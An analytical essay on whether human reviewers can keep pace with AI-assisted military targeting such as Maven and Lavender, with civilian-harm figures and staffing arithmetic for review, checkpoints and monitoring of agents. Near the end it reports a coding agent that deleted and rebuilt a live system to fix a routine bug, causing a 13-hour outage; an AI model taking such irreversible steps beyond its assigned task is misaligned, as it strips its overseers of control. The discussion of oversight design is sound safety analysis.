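CSIS says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said AI tools can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds.

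Going by the formula, people could probably check even this many strikes. A thousand strikes in a day is about 42 an hour. Giving each target a final ten-minute check would take about nine people on duty, and giving it an hour would take 52. Strikes averaged about 14 an hour over the 38 days, and at that rate three people on duty could give each target a ten-minute check.

The real requirement would be higher because strikes come in waves, and one target may need an image analyst, a lawyer and someone who knows the neighbourhood. Staff also have to check many targets that nobody strikes. But even several times 52 is a small number for a force with tens of thousands of Maven users, so it is hard to blame the failure to recheck the school in Minab on the number of strikes alone.

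### Twenty seconds per target

Israel's Lavender system is the best-known example of reviews that were reportedly too short to catch many errors. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). Lavender marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists without checking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds checking that the target was male.

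The system was reportedly wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Checking that the target is male catches some of these errors, such as when the software has picked a woman, but not when it has picked the wrong man or a man with no real connection to Hamas.

Another officer recalled 36,000 targets waiting. Fifty people could review them in less than a day at 20 seconds each, or in 15 eight-hour days at ten minutes each. At the reported error rate, about 3,600 of the targets would be errors. Ten minutes each may not be enough to find them all, but a 15-day delay doesn't look prohibitive in a war that lasted for many months.

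The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives the army may attack, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). In the same response, the IDF said they direct strikes only at military targets and follow the rules on proportionality and precautions. The Washington Times (2024) reported that they also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful.

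The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army describes what its rules require and Abraham's sources describe what they did. A database can work as a target list if officers treat it as one. Opinio Juris points out that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army seems to have used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems. Records of how long officers spent on each target and what material they opened would settle much of the dispute, but only the army could release them.

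### Somalia before and after Maven

Few people have tried to measure what happens to civilians when AI enters targeting. An exception is Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept in November. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the US military introduced Maven's computer vision at a base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of suspected American strikes in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, to which the table adds the deaths per strike:

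| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the rise in the number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

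The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. With so few strikes, chance alone would produce a rise from one in seven to slightly more than one in five about a quarter of the time.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Around that time, the administration loosened these rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and deaths even without AI.

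Nobody outside the military can separate these causes, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. He concludes only that there is no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven caused the increase.

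A 2019 strike in Syria that he describes shows how detection software can add decisions. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was trained on it. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later said that he and two friends had been on their way home from work. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Without Maven, the commander might not have faced a decision about that vehicle, but a vehicle that really carried fighters might also have gone unseen.

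Software could make each strike safer for civilians and still increase the total number of civilian deaths. If it halved the civilian deaths per strike but led a force to strike three times as often, 50 percent more civilians would die. A commander might accept this increase if the additional strikes achieved enough, but should know about it.

Supporters of Maven, such as CSIS, claim that it keeps or improves rigour, and a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians. The best reason to expect fewer errors comes from Probasco, who writes that without Maven, staff do everything from collecting data to matching munitions by hand and can make mistakes at each step. Software that carries coordinates from one stage to the next should reduce copying errors.

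But it won't correct a wrong label, and its own detections may be poor. Manson reports that the first Maven models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, where Maven's developers got much of their first training footage, and today's models are presumably much better. Still, many claims about how well military AI works remain untested, according to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*. Neither side in this argument has published a count of errors and civilian harm in similar strikes with and without Maven, which would settle it.

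Such a count is becoming harder for outsiders to make. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and that it carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026.

### When there are too few reviewers

An agency that can't hire enough reviewers has several alternatives to letting the ones it has speed up. To compare them, suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations an hour and 50 of them are wrong. Each review takes ten minutes, and reviewers spend 80 percent of their time reviewing. For simplicity, assume they catch every error in the cases they review. These figures are invented, as is the performance of the ranking and the second AI system.

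| Response | Reviewers on duty | Errors that get through each hour | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 208 | None | Review times fall as the queue grows |
| Cap the rate at what 20 people can review | 20 | None, but 904 cases an hour have to wait | Managers raise the cap without adding staff |
| Rank by risk and review the top 200 | 42 | 15, if the top 200 contain 35 of the errors | Complaints come from cases that nobody reviewed |
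| Review a random 2 percent | 4 | 49 | The error rate rises and nobody suspends the system |
| Have a second AI system flag doubtful cases | 18 | 10, if it flags 40 of the errors and 48 sound cases | Both systems make the same mistakes |
| Rely on rules and institutions | None for single cases | Whatever the rules didn't foresee | Exceptions multiply, or inspectors' posts stay empty |

A cap on the number of cases preserves the time for each review, so it is the natural choice for decisions that can kill someone. The agency uses the formula to calculate the cap from the number of reviewers and the time each case needs. Twenty reviewers can spend ten minutes on each of 96 cases an hour, and if five fall ill, the cap drops to 72. The slower British-led shifts in the Iraq war were an informal version of such a cap.

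The cap fails when the reviewers' superiors want more decisions. A commander who demands 2,000 targets can raise the limit, or staff can get round it by bundling ten buildings into one "decision". Waiting also does harm, because a launcher may escape or an asylum seeker may spend another year without knowing whether she can stay. If the software keeps producing 1,000 recommendations an hour, the growing queue will put pressure on reviewers, so the agency should slow the software down as well.

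Ranking cases by risk directs reviewers to those where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm. The ranking can be no more reliable than the information behind it, and the worst errors often leave no sign in the data the software uses. A target with an outdated label could rank near the bottom of the list because the software assigned that label high confidence.

An enemy can also learn what the system responds to. *Kill Chain* recounts that when the US Air Force scattered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North Vietnamese played recordings of truck engines and hung buckets of urine in trees to set off the chemical detectors. An enemy who learned what makes a case look low-risk could use similar tricks to keep a case away from reviewers. Reviewers should therefore also see some randomly chosen cases from the bottom of the list.

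Sampling takes little reviewer time because it measures errors instead of preventing them. It suits decisions that the agency can reverse, such as the order in which an office opens its files. Sampling is also slow to detect changes. If the software's error rate doubled from 5 to 10 percent, reviewers checking 20 cases an hour would need about 150 cases, or seven to eight hours, to have a good chance of distinguishing the change from random variation. By then the software would have made about 750 wrong recommendations. The sample is useful only if someone has to act on the result, so an agency should decide beforehand what error rate would lead it to suspend the tool.

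A second AI system can check every case, which people can't, and in the example it cuts the number of reviewers from 208 to 18. Maven's new ability to flag inconsistencies in the intelligence on a target is a step towards this. But if both systems use the same wrong record, or were trained on the same data, the second will tend to approve the first one's mistakes. The same problem arises when human reviewers all consult one database. The agency should give the checker a separate source of evidence and test it with planted errors. It also has to monitor how carefully people review cases after the checker, since a reviewer who believes that software has already screened a case may hardly look at it.

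Opponents of live review, such as Santoro and Green, would put most of the effort into design, rules and institutions. This approach handles volume best, because a rule against striking any building with children nearby applies whether there are ten targets or ten thousand. But a single change can also affect every case at once. In Somalia, the requirement of near certainty governed every strike in the area. When the administration loosened it, the risk to civilians could rise even if every reviewer was careful.

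Institutions can weaken in the same way, as the Pentagon's testing office and civilian-harm teams did when they lost staff. An agency that relies on such institutions needs some protection for their budgets, and should have to use the software less if those institutions shrink.

Most agencies will need a mixture of methods. I would cap the number of irreversible decisions, rank and sample the rest, and use a second AI system to find more cases for people to look at, but never to clear a case that a person would otherwise have reviewed. An agency should also write down, before it gets busy, how it will respond when the queue reaches a given length. Otherwise tired staff will choose for themselves, and the easiest choice is to approve cases faster.

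### Losing the skill to review

All these responses assume that reviewers stay as skilled as they were when the agency tested them. Bainbridge warned that operators of automated plants would lose skills they no longer practised. That warning applies more strongly as the number of decisions grows, because each reviewer does less of the original work. A caseworker who sees only flagged passages, for example, gets little practice at reading a whole interview.

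*Kill Chain* draws on two older writers to explain the loss. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, observed that most intelligence is false and that reports contradict one another. In Baker's reading, commanders learn to judge by working through that confusion. Software that merges the reports before anyone sees them saves commanders effort but also removes that practice. Harry Braverman, who wrote about factory and office work in the 1970s, argued that managers gain control by separating planning from execution, which leaves workers to carry out decisions made elsewhere. Both arguments are plausible, but neither measures how quickly targeting officers or caseworkers lose their skills.

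If 20 soldiers do the work of 2,000, far fewer people learn targeting, and the senior officers who approve strikes in 15 years will come from that smaller group. The force would also struggle to return to its old methods if an enemy jammed its networks or a supplier withdrew a model.

Some old skills aren't worth keeping, and reviewers also gain new ones, as the soldiers in Scarlet Dragon did when they learned how weather affected the algorithm. The skills to protect are those a reviewer needs to notice when the software is wrong, such as interpreting a raw image or judging whether a source is credible.

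The simplest protection is regular practice on complete cases without AI. If reviewers spend 10 percent of their working time on this, the share left for ordinary reviews falls from 80 to 70 percent, and by the formula the Army would need about 238 people instead of 208. Some of the practice time still contributes to reviewing, because the cases can be real ones and can also serve as blind second reviews.

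An agency can track reviewers' skill by giving them a few cases with known answers each year, without the software, and comparing the results with earlier ones. If experienced staff are getting worse, or new staff never reach the old standard, the catch rate from the original test is no longer a reliable measure of their performance. If the office stops working during an outage until the software comes back, that may also be a sign that nobody there can still do the job without it.

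### When agents carry out whole chains of steps

The formula counts decisions, which becomes difficult when an AI agent does the work. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, choosing each one itself. Asked to prepare a target for review, an agent might search the images, choose a building, look up its record, estimate the civilian harm, pick a weapon and write the summary. The person makes one decision to start the agent and one at the end, but the agent makes all those in between.

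Maven already has some tools of this kind. CSIS describes Maven Agent Studio, which gives users assistants that can draw on a command's own information and tools. Another tool lets people build functions around a language model without writing code. In a March 2026 demonstration, an agent received drone detections and recommended next steps. If many of Maven's users build assistants and functions like these, a command may not know how many small decisions it has automated.

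Errors add up over a long series of steps. If an agent takes 100 steps and gets each one right 99 percent of the time, about 63 percent of its tasks will contain at least one mistake, assuming that mistakes are independent. Many of these mistakes will be harmless, and a good agent will correct some of them. But if it chooses the wrong building in the second step, all its later work will be about that building and will look consistent. The final reviewer would then be given a thick file based on one error, as were the officers who approved the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

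Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Signals in the Noise* that oversight also gets worse as agents prove useful, because operators check the output less critically, lose track of what the agent has done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give away. The argument is based on a literature review and interviews with 14 specialists, so it is informed opinion about a likely pattern and doesn't show how fast or how often it happens.

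They give an example from December 2025, when Amazon's cloud business assigned a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent decided the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. Whoever assigned the task had presumably agreed to a small repair, but nothing required the agent to come back for approval when its plan became much bigger.

A checkpoint before any irreversible step would have stopped it. Suppose a staff runs 200 agent tasks an hour, each with 100 steps. The choice of what people review makes a large difference to how many the staff needs, again at 80 percent of working time:

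| What people review | Decisions per hour | Minutes each | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 20,000 | 1 | 417 |
| Three checkpoints per task | 600 | 5 | 63 |
| The finished result only | 200 | 10 | 42 |

Three checkpoints need only 50% more people than a single review at the end, and they can catch a misidentified building before the agent bases its argument on the mistake. One checkpoint should come early, once the agent has decided what the task is about, and another just before any irreversible action. Too many checkpoints would recreate the queue of decisions awaiting review, and people would start approving them in batches.

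Checkpoints also fail if the agent decides when it has reached one. Separate software should enforce them by blocking certain actions, such as deleting records or sending an order to a weapon, until a person approves them. Permissions, like advance authorisations, should expire. Bollinger and colleagues recommend monitoring how people respond to agents as well as what the agents do. A military command could count how often operators open an agent's log, and how many permissions they have added since the system passed its tests.

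The Pentagon wants many more autonomous machines. Its planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, with a mission that includes building "scalable" unmanned forces, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If one unit flies 50 drones and each refers a question to a person every ten minutes, the unit must answer 300 questions an hour. At a minute each, that would occupy five people full time. A unit with one supervisor would have to reduce the number of referrals, and a planner should decide before takeoff which questions to drop.
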